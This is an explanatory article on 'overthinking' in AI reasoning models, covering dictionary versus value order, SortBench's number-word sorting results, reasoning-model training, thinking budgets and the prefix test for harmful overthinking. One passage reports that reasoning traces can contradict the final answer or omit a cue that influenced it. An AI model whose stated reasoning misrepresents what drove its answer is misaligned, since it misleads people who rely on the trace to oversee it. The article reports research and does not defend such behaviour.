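# Overthinking in AI reasoning models on simple tasks

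## Background on reasoning models and dictionary order

AI researchers use the term overthinking when a language model keeps reasoning past the point where it helps, sometimes until it makes the answer worse. It is easiest to see on simple tasks, where long reasoning has little to improve. If a user asks a model to sort the list `["two", "one", "three"]` as text, the correct result is `["one", "three", "two"]`, because text is sorted by spelling. A model that reasons at length before answering may instead return `["one", "two", "three"]`, which orders the words by the numbers they name, or even `[1, 2, 3]`, which is in order but replaces the user's words with integers. Herbold (2025) recorded both kinds of error in *SortBench*, a benchmark of list-sorting tasks.

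### Dictionary order and value order

Lexicographic order extends dictionary order to any string, meaning any sequence of characters. The *Data Structures* chapter of the Python documentation describes how the programming language Python applies it. Python starts by comparing the first characters of the two strings. If they differ, the string with the earlier character goes first, and the remaining characters don't matter. If they match, Python compares the second characters, then the third, until a pair differs or one string runs out. If one runs out, the shorter string goes first, so "six" precedes "sixteen".

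In the opening example, "one" comes first because it begins with *o* and the other two words begin with *t*. Since "three" and "two" share a first letter, their order depends on the second, and "three" comes first because *h* is before *w* in the alphabet. The numbers these words stand for don't affect the order.

Value order sorts strings by the number each one stands for, regardless of spelling. The result can be very different from dictionary order, which arranges the words from one to ten as eight, five, four, nine, one, seven, six, ten, three, two, with no word in its counting position. But the two rules also agree on many pairs, such as "one" before "two" and "six" before "sixteen". A model can therefore sort a short list correctly while using the wrong rule, so a test of whether it sorts by spelling needs pairs on which the rules conflict, such as "two" and "three".

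Numerals raise the same conflict. Sorted as integers, 9 comes before 10, but sorted as text, "10" comes before "9" because the comparison ends at the first character and "1" precedes "9". Python treats numerals in quotation marks as strings and sorts them as text, and it treats those without quotation marks as numbers and sorts them by value. In *Sorting Techniques*, Python's official guide, Dalke and Hettinger give the mixed list `['twelve', '11', 10]`. Python will not compare a string with an integer, so they first convert every item to text, and the list sorts to `['10', '11', 'twelve']`.

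File names show why a person might want value order. Lexicographic order puts "file10" before "file2" because the first four letters match and "1" comes before "2". Most people looking through a folder would rather see file 2 first, so many file managers use what programmers call natural sorting, which reads a run of digits as one number. Preferring value order is therefore reasonable in itself, but it is an error when the user has asked for lexicographic order. Natural sorting would not justify the model's answer in the opening example either, because it applies only to digits, and "two" contains none.

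Python sorts strings by code point, the number Unicode assigns to each character. Every unaccented capital has a lower code point than any lowercase letter, so Python's order differs from a printed dictionary's, which catches out many beginners. In mathspp's tutorial *Natural alphabetical sorting*, sorting "banana", "APPLE" and "Coconut" gives "APPLE", "Coconut", "banana", because the code point of "C" is 67 and that of "b" is 98. A programmer who wants a printed dictionary's order has to tell Python to ignore case. Dalke and Hettinger add that alphabetical order varies between cultures even where the alphabet is the same. Lowercase English number words avoid these complications, and a request to sort them as Python strings has exactly one right answer.

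### What a reasoning model does

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the user's prompt and everything the model has written so far. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model is trained to first write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace remains part of the input while the model writes its answer, so a partial result or a mistake near the beginning can affect a much later step.

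Outsiders can read only some models' reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, displays its full trace, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) used these traces to study how the model reasons. OpenAI hid the raw traces of its o1 models and showed users a model-generated summary instead. Even a complete trace needs some caution, because it is text that the model produced. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes cases in which the trace contradicts the final answer or leaves out a cue that demonstrably influenced it.

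Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published its recipe. For a first model, R1-Zero, the company used problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem. A program compared the final answer with the known solution or ran the code against test cases, and a further reward of equal weight went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer in separately marked sections. The training algorithm then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

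score = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the sixteen attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for layout. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

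DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself. An attempt that finds the answer in its second line and then rechecks it for ten pages earns the same reward as one that stops after the second line. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer during training, though DeepSeek did not reward length itself, and at one stage the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when rechecking its work. R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added training on worked examples and, late in the process, rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hu and colleagues describe this combination of worked examples and reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for reasoning models.

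Smaller models often learn to reason through distillation, in which a developer collects reasoning traces from a large model and trains a smaller one to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek did this with R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The distilled versions range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), and are built on existing Qwen and Llama models. A "70B" model with R1 in its name is therefore a Llama or Qwen model trained on R1's traces, and it may make different mistakes from R1.

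Distillation can take little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the solutions correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the smaller model to learn the process of reasoning more than the answers.

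### Why longer reasoning was expected to help

The expectation that more reasoning improves accuracy goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model's accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. For a reasoning model, test-time compute depends mostly on how many reasoning tokens it writes. The evidence was a chart of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without such training, solved 12 per cent.

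OpenAI's explanation was that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was failing. More generally, Muennighoff and colleagues expected sequential computation to scale better than parallel computation because later steps in a long trace can build on earlier results. In parallel computation, such as when a model answers the same question 64 times and the majority answer is chosen, no attempt benefits from any other.

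Both arguments suit hard problems, where a first attempt is usually wrong or incomplete, but are much weaker when the first attempt is already right. Once a model has written `["one", "three", "two"]`, it has no error left to find, and further reasoning can only keep the answer or replace it with a wrong one. OpenAI noted in 2024 that human raters did not prefer o1-preview, its early release of o1, to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks.

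### Thinking budgets

Testing whether extra reasoning helps or harms requires varying how much a model reasons. A thinking budget is a setting or prompt used to vary this amount. The simplest kind is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to think briefly or to stay within a set number of tokens or steps, although the model may not comply.

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which controls the length of a model's reasoning without relying on the model's compliance. To shorten a trace, the experimenter inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen a trace, the experimenter suppresses that marker and appends "Wait". In their illustration, the model counts the letter *r* in "raspberry" and arrives at 2. After "Wait" is appended, it rereads the question, counts again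 and correctly answers 3. *Budget Internalization* (November 2026) still uses this method, removing the final answer and end marker from a small Qwen model's finished response and appending "Wait".

This control over length is exact, but it makes the results harder to interpret. "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider, and the experimenter inserted it, not the model. A model that abandons a correct answer after a forced "Wait" might well have kept it if left alone.

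Commercial providers let users control the thinking budget through a setting called "effort". OpenAI's developer documentation lists levels from none through low, medium and high to max, though not every model accepts every level, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Anthropic recommends its effort setting for controlling the depth of reasoning in Claude models that adjust their reasoning to each request. An effort level does not specify a number of tokens. At lower levels Claude may skip reasoning on simple problems, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service AWS, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that no level guarantees reasoning on a given request. In Anthropic's programming tool, the setting also affects how many files the model reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. An experiment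 that compares low and high effort may therefore vary more than the length of the trace.

Much of the published research on overthinking tested 2025 models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its API and marked o1 as deprecated. It also says its current models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, which many critics found the older models failed to do. Error rates from 2025 are evidence of how this kind of model can fail, but they are not estimates of how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 fails today.

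### Verbose overthinking, harmful overthinking and inability

Writers use "overthinking" for both wasted reasoning and reasoning that does damage, and Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) proposed separate terms in *Thinking Past the Answer*. In both cases, a model keeps reasoning after it reaches a correct answer. It ends with the same answer in verbose overthinking and with a wrong one in harmful overthinking. Neither term covers plain inability, in which the model never reaches the right answer at any point in its trace.

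Suppose a model is asked to put the words "one", "two" and "three" in dictionary order. If it reaches the correct order, "one, three, two", and rechecks it four times before answering, its reasoning trace is verbose and wastes time and money. If it reaches the correct order but then considers that the words stand for numbers and answers "one, two, three", the overthinking is harmful. A model that sorted by number from the start would give the same wrong answer without ever having reached the right one, so the final answer alone doesn't show whether overthinking caused the error. To find out, researchers cut the trace off at a chosen point and make the model answer from the part before it, called a prefix.

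## Sorting number words by value instead of as text

Nearly all the published evidence that reasoning models sort number words by value comes from SortBench, which Herbold released in April 2025. Sorting is tedious for people but not difficult, and a program can check every answer. It also requires a language model to separate a word's spelling from its meaning, though it learned the two together. Herbold deliberately included number words as a trap, because their alphabetical order differs from their numerical order.

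### Prompts and lists

In every test, the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, told the model to sort the list "according to the common sorting of the used data type in Python". It also stated that the output "must only contain the sorted list and nothing else" and that the "format of the list must stay the same". The user's message was always "Sort the following list:" followed by the list in Python notation, with quotation marks around strings but not numbers. Herbold gave no worked examples and did not adapt the wording to any model, arguing that such a basic skill should not need it.

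A random generator produced eighteen types of list. Three basic types contain whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, decimals in the same range, and English words. Nine advanced types are harder. Five of them hold numbers that are very large, very close together or partly negative, and the other four hold strings:

- random five-letter strings in lower case
- random five-letter strings in mixed case
- English words with the same letter added three times at the front, as in "rrrHello"
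- number words from one to 1,000.

Six "debug" types check whether a model can copy a list without altering it. They reuse the basic lists, either already sorted or with every item appearing twice.

Each type comes in eight lengths that double from 2 items to 256, with ten lists at each length, for 80 lists of number words and 1,440 lists altogether. Herbold gave them to seven models. Two were reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which SortBench lists as DeepSeek-r1. The other five answer without a reasoning trace: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Herbold left out OpenAI's larger o1 because it would have cost too much to run.

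### How the scores work

SortBench scores the order of the items, their identity and the format of the output separately. The sorting score looks only at the returned list. It uses UP, the share of all pairs in the wrong order, and UN, the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order:

sorting = 1 − (UP + UN) ÷ 2

The faithfulness score compares the returned items with the original ones. I⁺ is the number of added items divided by the length of the original list, with a cap at 1, and I⁻ is the number of missing items divided by the same length:

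faithfulness = 1 − (I⁺ + I⁻) ÷ 2

Validity is 1 for a proper Python list with items of the right type. It drops to 0.75 for small defects, such as a missing closing bracket or items that need conversion to the expected type. An output that contains a list but needs a specially written parser gets 0.5, and an output with no usable list gets 0. The three combine into a total for each list:

total = validity × (sorting + faithfulness) ÷ 2

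The three-word list from the opening example shows how the scoring works, with validity taken as 1 for both answers below. The answer `[1, 2, 3]` is in perfect order, so sorting is 1, but it omits all three words and adds three new items, so faithfulness is 0 and the total is 0.50. The answer `["one", "two", "three"]` keeps every word, so faithfulness is 1. One of its three pairs is in the wrong order ("two" before "three"), as is one of its two neighbouring pairs. Sorting is therefore 1 − (1/3 + 1/2) ÷ 2, or 0.58, and the total is 0.79.

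Turning words into integers ruins faithfulness but doesn't affect the sorting score, while putting the words in counting order lowers the sorting score and leaves faithfulness intact. A low sorting score alone cannot identify value order, because a muddled list can score just as badly. When the words from one to ten are in counting order, 27 of 45 pairs and five of nine neighbouring pairs are out of alphabetical order. That gives a sorting score of 0.42, a little worse than the 0.5 a random shuffle would average, but the total score is 0.71, which looks respectable.

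Herbold calculated one score per model and type of list by averaging the totals at each length and weighting each average by the number of items in the list. Lists of 256 items therefore account for just over half of the weight in a model's score, and all the lists of 16 items or fewer account for about 6 per cent. Readers need the separate results for each length to see how a model handles short lists.

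### Results

o3-mini came first overall. The scores across all eighteen types were:

| Model | Reasoning model | Total | Sorting | Faithfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 0.842 | 0.919 | 0.823 | 0.963 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.819 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 0.795 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
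| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.704 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-r1 70B | yes | 0.524 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

Formatting explains much of the differences between the models' results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted better than GPT-4o but ranked well below it, largely because it kept leaving off the closing bracket. Herbold could statistically distinguish GPT-4o from o3-mini only on lists of 256 items.

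Number words were one of o3-mini's two weak points. Its sorting score on them stayed very high, but its faithfulness fell because it often replaced the words with integers and sorted those, as Herbold saw in the output. The models without reasoning traces did not do this. o3-mini's other weakness was losing items from long lists of random strings, prefixed words and very small decimals, all of which take many tokens to write.

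"Often" needs some qualification, and the scores by length supply it.

| Items in list | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-r1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.909 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.906 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| 32 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.925 | 0.719 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.897 | 0.742 |
| 128 | 0.986 | 0.932 | 0.846 | 0.647 |
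| 256 | 0.963 | 0.873 | 0.528 | 0.345 |

Up to 16 items, o3-mini averaged 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000, so it must have sorted every list correctly, including those with number words. There are 180 lists at each length, and a list converted entirely to integers scores at most 0.50, so a single full conversion would raise the standard deviation to about 0.037. The standard deviations at 32 and 64 items were lower, at 0.027 and 0.025, which rules out full conversions there too. The conversions must therefore have come from the longest lists. The same arithmetic allows at most one among the ten number-word lists of 128 items and four among the ten of 256. On this evidence, o3-mini would have sorted a short list such as "two", "one", "three" correctly.

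DeepSeek-r1 made mistakes at every length, even on lists of two items, but most of its lost marks had little to do with sorting by value. On the advanced lists, its sorting score (0.836) was almost the same as Llama 3.1's (0.843), but its validity score was much lower (0.593 against 0.836). It often added an explanation after the list, numbered the items, or put them in the LaTeX box used for final answers in mathematics. Herbold also found that it sorted some lists of number words by value or converted them to numerals, but does not say how many.

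### What the traces contained

DeepSeek-r1's traces usually began with the correct observation that the input was a list of strings to be sorted lexicographically. When the reasoning stopped there, the model did the task as intended. Herbold describes three ways in which further reasoning led to errors.

In some traces, the model compared the first two items letter by letter, then brought in the next item, and continued like this. Its answer eventually became a general explanation of how sorting works, with the first few words of the list as examples, instead of a sorted list.

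In other traces, the model looked for relationships between the items. Given a list of numbers, it tried to find an equation that would generate them as a sequence, then returned a description of the pattern. The number-word errors belong in this group too, since the most obvious relationship between "two" and "three" is their numerical order. In some of the number-word traces, the model correctly stated that the list held strings and needed lexicographic order, but still sorted the words by value.

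In a third group, the model wrote out the whole list repeatedly, checking for mistakes between copies. It could drop an item or break the format each time, and the lists got worse with repetition.

Herbold also compared trace length with output validity. On average, traces were by far the longest when the output contained no usable list, next longest when it needed a special parser, and shortest when the list was valid or nearly valid. Herbold attributes this to long traces pushing the instruction further from the answer.

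This evidence is weaker than it looks. A list of 256 items gives a model more to reason about than a list of four and is harder to return intact, so long lists would produce both long traces and bad output even if the reasoning did no harm. A fair comparison would use lists of the same length. Herbold also didn't read all the traces, and noticed the three patterns while investigating outputs that would not parse, so similar long traces may have ended in a good list.

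For o3-mini, Herbold could see only the reasoning summaries on the ChatGPT website, and had the model sort one list of 256 items there for each task. Every summary began by restating the request with the correct data type and order. About half the summaries ended there, and all of those lists were sorted correctly. Some of the longer ones included a remark that Python's built-in sorting function would be more convenient. The longest reasoning was for plain English words. Its summary covered many individual letters and switched from English to German and back, and the result was the worst of the set. The summariser may have introduced the change of language.

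Herbold ran the number-word task twice. In one run, o3-mini sorted the words lexicographically, ignoring that they stood for numbers. In the other, it converted them to integers and sorted those. The model could therefore treat the words as strings, but it didn't do so consistently. Two runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### Whether the reasoning caused the errors

Only dictionary order was correct, because the prompt specified Python's ordering and the words were in quotation marks, although a person who asks for number words in order may well want counting order. The requirement to keep the format also ruled out integers. The prompt never used the word "alphabetical", so the models had to work out which rule applied. Both reasoning models did. o3-mini's summaries began with the correct order, and DeepSeek-r1 sometimes stated it and then sorted by value anyway,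 so a misread prompt cannot explain those cases.

They still don't meet Caldarella and colleagues' definition of harmful overthinking. A model that writes "these should be sorted lexicographically" has found the right rule but hasn't yet produced the right list. To show that the later reasoning caused the error, Herbold would have had to cut the trace just after that sentence and make the model answer. The benchmark also didn't vary the thinking budget, which would have shown whether o3-mini converted more lists when it reasoned for longer.

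Without such a test, the argument depends on comparing different models, and o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in far more than the presence of a trace. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1, both of which Herbold tested, are a closer match. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek made its model by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 800,000 samples. The reasoning model did worse than Llama 3.1 at every length and scored 0.524 overall against 0.704. This somewhat supports the idea that learning to reason made sorting worse. But Llama 3.1 and 3.3 are different models, and distillation changes how a model formats its answers as well as how it reasons, so either change could cause a drop in validity.

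The test setup may also have put DeepSeek-r1 at a disadvantage. The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* advises users to avoid a system prompt and put every instruction in the user's message. SortBench put the rules about Python's ordering and the output format in the system prompt, and the user's message only asked for the list to be sorted. For a model that gives little weight to system prompts, that leaves a request to sort a list of number words, which is ambiguous. This would not explain the traces that stated the rule correctly, but it might explain some of the others and many of the formatting failures.

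The model's context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once, may also have caused some of the failures. Herbold chose the maximum list length so that the prompts and list would come to about 4,096 tokens and the sorted copy would fit within 8,192. That leaves little room for reasoning, and DeepSeek-r1's outputs were several times the expected length. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. If the model ran in a much smaller window than that, its longest traces would have been cut off or would have pushed the instruction out of the window, and the resulting failures would be due more to the set-up than to overthinking.

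GPT-4o, which produces no reasoning trace, did not convert number words to integers, but it didn't sort them reliably in long lists either. It had the same trouble with random strings and prefixed words, so the most likely explanation is that it was bad at sorting long lists of unusual strings. SortBench's scores can't confirm this because they don't record whether the misplaced number words had moved towards numerical order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a more useful comparison because it handled number words very well without a reasoning trace, which shows that the task does not require one.

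The best-supported finding is therefore narrow. Two early-2025 reasoning models sometimes replaced number words with their values, in some cases after stating the correct rule. The five models without traces did not replace the words with integers. It is still unclear how much of this came from the length of the reasoning and how much from the way the two models were built or run.

### The reverse confusion: 9.11 and 9.9

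Language models also make the opposite and better-known error of ordering numbers like labels when the user wants them ordered by value. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, a model may say 9.11, which does come after 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections. *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, records a typical exchange. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison among the simple problems that language models have gotten wrong.

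Judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 comes from reading the digits after the point as whole numbers, since 11 is larger than 9. Natural sorting treats numbers in file names the same way. Dictionary order instead puts "9.11" before "9.9", just as it puts "10" before "9", so a model that compared the two as plain strings would get the right answer by luck.

Written reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model prompted to think step by step, trying to compare 9.11 with 9.8. The model correctly notes that the whole-number parts are equal, then argues that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. It states this wrong rule clearly and applies it without error. This is not overthinking in either sense, since the model never reaches the right answer.

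A common explanation for why models judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 is the way numbers are split into tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that a model often receives 9.11 as the three tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". The tokens don't mark 11 as hundredths and 9 as tenths, so the model compares the last tokens and picks 11. This probably explains why models are prone to the mistake, but not when they make it.

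Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare 9.8 and 9.11, using the same question in different layouts. The model was wrong every time with "Q:" and "A:" around the question, and 95 per cent of the time in a chat layout. It was always right with a plainer layout that ended in "Answer:". It also compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both the Q/A and plain layouts, although 8.12, like 9.11, has two decimal places. Sandoval ran each layout 1,000 times, but with the model set to pick its most likely next token, so the runs amount to little more than one test repeated.

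Sandoval then copied some of the model's internal activity from a successful run into a failing one. The activity came from attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, in the tenth of the model's 32 layers. This corrected the wrong answers, and copying in the other direction made right answers wrong. So the model could compare these two decimals correctly, but whether it did depended on the layout of the question. The fix did not work for 10.9 and 10.11, which the model also got wrong, so it may be specific to a few pairs of numbers.

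That resembles o3-mini's two runs on number words. In both cases the model had a suitable rule and a competing one, and something other than the content of the question led it to favour one of them. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found a more general version of this mixture. They asked six models without reasoning traces to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and tried to predict the ratings from two measures. One was numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, which makes 1 and 2 further apart than 901 and 902. The other was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, which makes 100 and 200 very close because they differ in one digit.

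Numerical distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21 per cent, and the two together about 73 per cent. Marjieh and colleagues repeated the test with each number marked as a string or as an integer, using Python's `str()` and `int()`. Marking the numbers as strings raised the share that edit distance explained to 31 per cent and lowered the numerical share to 41 per cent, so numerical distance was still the better predictor.

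The confusion can also lead to wrong decisions. In another test, Marjieh and colleagues asked a model to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a target. If the target is 331 and the choices are 231 and 357, the answer is 357, which is 26 away, but 231 looks more like the target because it differs by one digit. They found that this resemblance could lead to incorrect choices.

These experiments used digits, and the models rated or chose numbers rather than sorting lists, but the findings make SortBench's result less surprising. If labelling a number as a string only partly suppresses the influence of its value, quotation marks around "two" and "three" may not suppress it completely either. The experiments also suggest that the tendency to use a number's value exists before any reasoning begins. If so, a long trace gives that tendency more opportunities to appear but doesn't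 create it.

### Later sorting tests

Herbold planned to release a new version of SortBench every year, with fresh lists that models could not have memorised, and proposed harder versions with other languages, fractions and clothing sizes. As of December 2026, no second release appears to have come out, and there seems to be no independent replication of the number-word test or published result on it for a model released in 2026. Research on sorting has gone in other directions. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, for example, Yang, Wang and colleagues split a list among many agents and measured how well they coordinated.

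Two later studies did vary the amount of reasoning on sorting tasks, though neither used number words. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 500 lists of two to five numbers to sort by value. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and often shared their leading digits. GPT-5 sorted 98.4 per cent of the lists correctly at its minimal reasoning setting and 99.8 per cent at its high setting, a difference of seven lists, while its average output grew from 39 tokens to 669. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 100 per cent to 99.8 per cent, a difference of one list. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 99.6 per cent with reasoning off and with it on, but used about 36 times as many tokens with it on.

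Extra reasoning on those lists was mostly wasted but did no visible harm. The lists were short, and the numbers had no second meaning to distract the model. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) used longer lists of historical items that the models had already shown they could date. GPT-5 ordered them without error at medium and high reasoning effort, but did worse on the longer lists at low and minimal effort. So more reasoning can improve sorting when the challenge is keeping track of many items and each item's meaning indicates the right order.

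These studies don't test cases where the meaning of the words suggests the wrong order, as it does when number words have to be sorted alphabetically. A small experiment could test this. The same model would sort number words and random strings, in lists of equal length, at several effort levels, and researchers would count how many misplaced number words had moved towards their counting position. If errors rose with effort on the number words but not on the random strings, the extra reasoning would be the likely cause.

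## Reaching the right answer and then leaving it

SortBench left open whether a model ever had the right list and then gave it up, but researchers have looked for this directly in other tasks. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from simple arithmetic. The problem is to find how many different values 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can take when brackets are placed in different ways. A reasoning model works out that there are four: 144, 126, 122 and 121. It then brings up the 14 ways to place the brackets, sets out to check them all, and answers 14. When Song and colleagues end the reasoning just after the four values, the model answers 4.

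### The prefix test

To count such cases, Caldarella and colleagues let the model write a full trace, then split it into steps at the line breaks. They add a fixed sentence to every prefix, from the empty one to the complete trace, to make the model answer at once: "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." A second, smaller model extracts the answer, which they compare with the known solution.

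For a trace of N steps, the definitions are:

z(i) = 1 if the answer forced after step i is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

τ = the smallest i for which z(i) = 1

h = 1 if τ exists and z(N) = 0, and otherwise h = 0

H = the average of h over all the questions in a benchmark

τ marks the first correct prefix, h marks a trace that was right at some point and wrong at the end, and H is the harmful overthinking rate. An invented trace for the sorting task from the opening example shows how they work. The model has to sort "two", "one" and "three" as text.

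| i | Step just written | Forced answer | z(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning yet) | one, two, three | 0 |
| 1 | These are strings, so spelling decides. | one, three, two | 1 |
| 2 | "three" precedes "two" because h precedes w. | one, three, two | 1 |
| 3 | But the words stand for 1, 2 and 3. | one, two, three | 0 |
| 4 | The request was for text order, though. | one, three, two | 1 |
| 5 | Still, people expect to see them in counting order. | one, two, three | 0 |

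The model's answer is first correct after step 1, so τ = 1. The trace has N = 5 steps and the final answer is wrong (z(5) = 0), so h = 1 and the trace counts as harmful overthinking. If the model had stopped after step 4, its answer would have been correct, h would be 0, and the three steps after τ would count as verbose overthinking. If every forced answer had been "one, two, three", τ would not exist and the error would count as inability.

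Caldarella and colleagues also calculate the accuracy a model would have if someone who knew the solutions stopped each trace at its first correct prefix. This accuracy is higher than that of full-length reasoning by exactly H, the share of questions where the model is right at some point but wrong at the end. Stopping at the first correct prefix makes the answers to these questions correct. It doesn't change the score on the other questions, where the model is either never right or right at the end.

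The gap between the two accuracies is therefore the same number presented in another way, not separate evidence of harmful overthinking. It can never be negative, however well or badly a model reasons. Users also could not obtain the higher accuracy, because finding the first correct prefix requires knowing the answer.

### Rates and kinds of error

Caldarella and colleagues tested two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on two hard benchmarks, GPQA and AIME 2025. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME 2025 is that year's edition of the mathematics exam OpenAI used to evaluate o1. All accuracies and rates below are percentages.

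| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full length | First correct prefix | Harmful rate | Average steps, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 | 125.5 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 372.5 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 | 177.1 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 | 514.2 |

Taken at face value, the figures mean that Qwen3 had the right answer at some point on half of the GPQA questions it got wrong. Reasoning still helped both models on balance, since full-length accuracy is well above accuracy without reasoning in every row. The AIME figures may be less reliable. The exam has 30 problems, and 58.3 per cent of 30 is not a whole number, so the figures must come from a subset of the problems or from several traces per problem. If the subset was small, one or two problems could change them substantially.

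Most of the experiments used models that answer questions about images. Five of these models had harmful overthinking rates of 3.9 to 7.8 per cent on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams and the easiest of the six in the study. They scored between 79.6 and 82.9 per cent on it without reasoning, and reasoning raised their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. On MathVision, a much harder set of mathematics problems with figures, the harmful overthinking rate for one model, R1-VL, reached 23.3 per cent. Across the image benchmarks, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice questions (11 per cent).

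To find out what went wrong in 4,842 harmful cases, Caldarella and colleagues gave another language model the last correct prefix and the full trace for each case, and asked it to label the error after that prefix as visual, calculation or logical. Calculation errors were never the most common kind for any combination of model and benchmark, and they often made up less than a tenth of the errors. Visual errors, such as miscounting the bricks in a picture, dominated where the task depended on looking closely. Logical errors dominated on more abstract problems, making up 70.9 per cent of errors for R1-VL on the MathVerse benchmark.

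The logical category is the closest to the number-word case. In one example, the model was asked which animal would become rarer if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, kept reasoning, and changed its answer to herring, even though it had correctly explained that herring would increase. DeepSeek-r1 contradicted itself in a similar way when it stated the rule for sorting strings and then sorted by value. But the labelling model had to pick a category even when the case was ambiguous, and "logical error" covered any change of answer without a new visual or numerical reason. A high share of logical errors may therefore include many changes that had no identifiable cause.

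### Lucky guesses

The prefix test also counts a model as right when it briefly reaches the correct answer by luck. Suppose a model answers four-option questions by guessing at random, with a new guess at each of ten prefixes. The chance that all ten guesses are wrong is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. Stopping at the first correct prefix would therefore give the model an accuracy of about 94 per cent, even though every answer is a guess.

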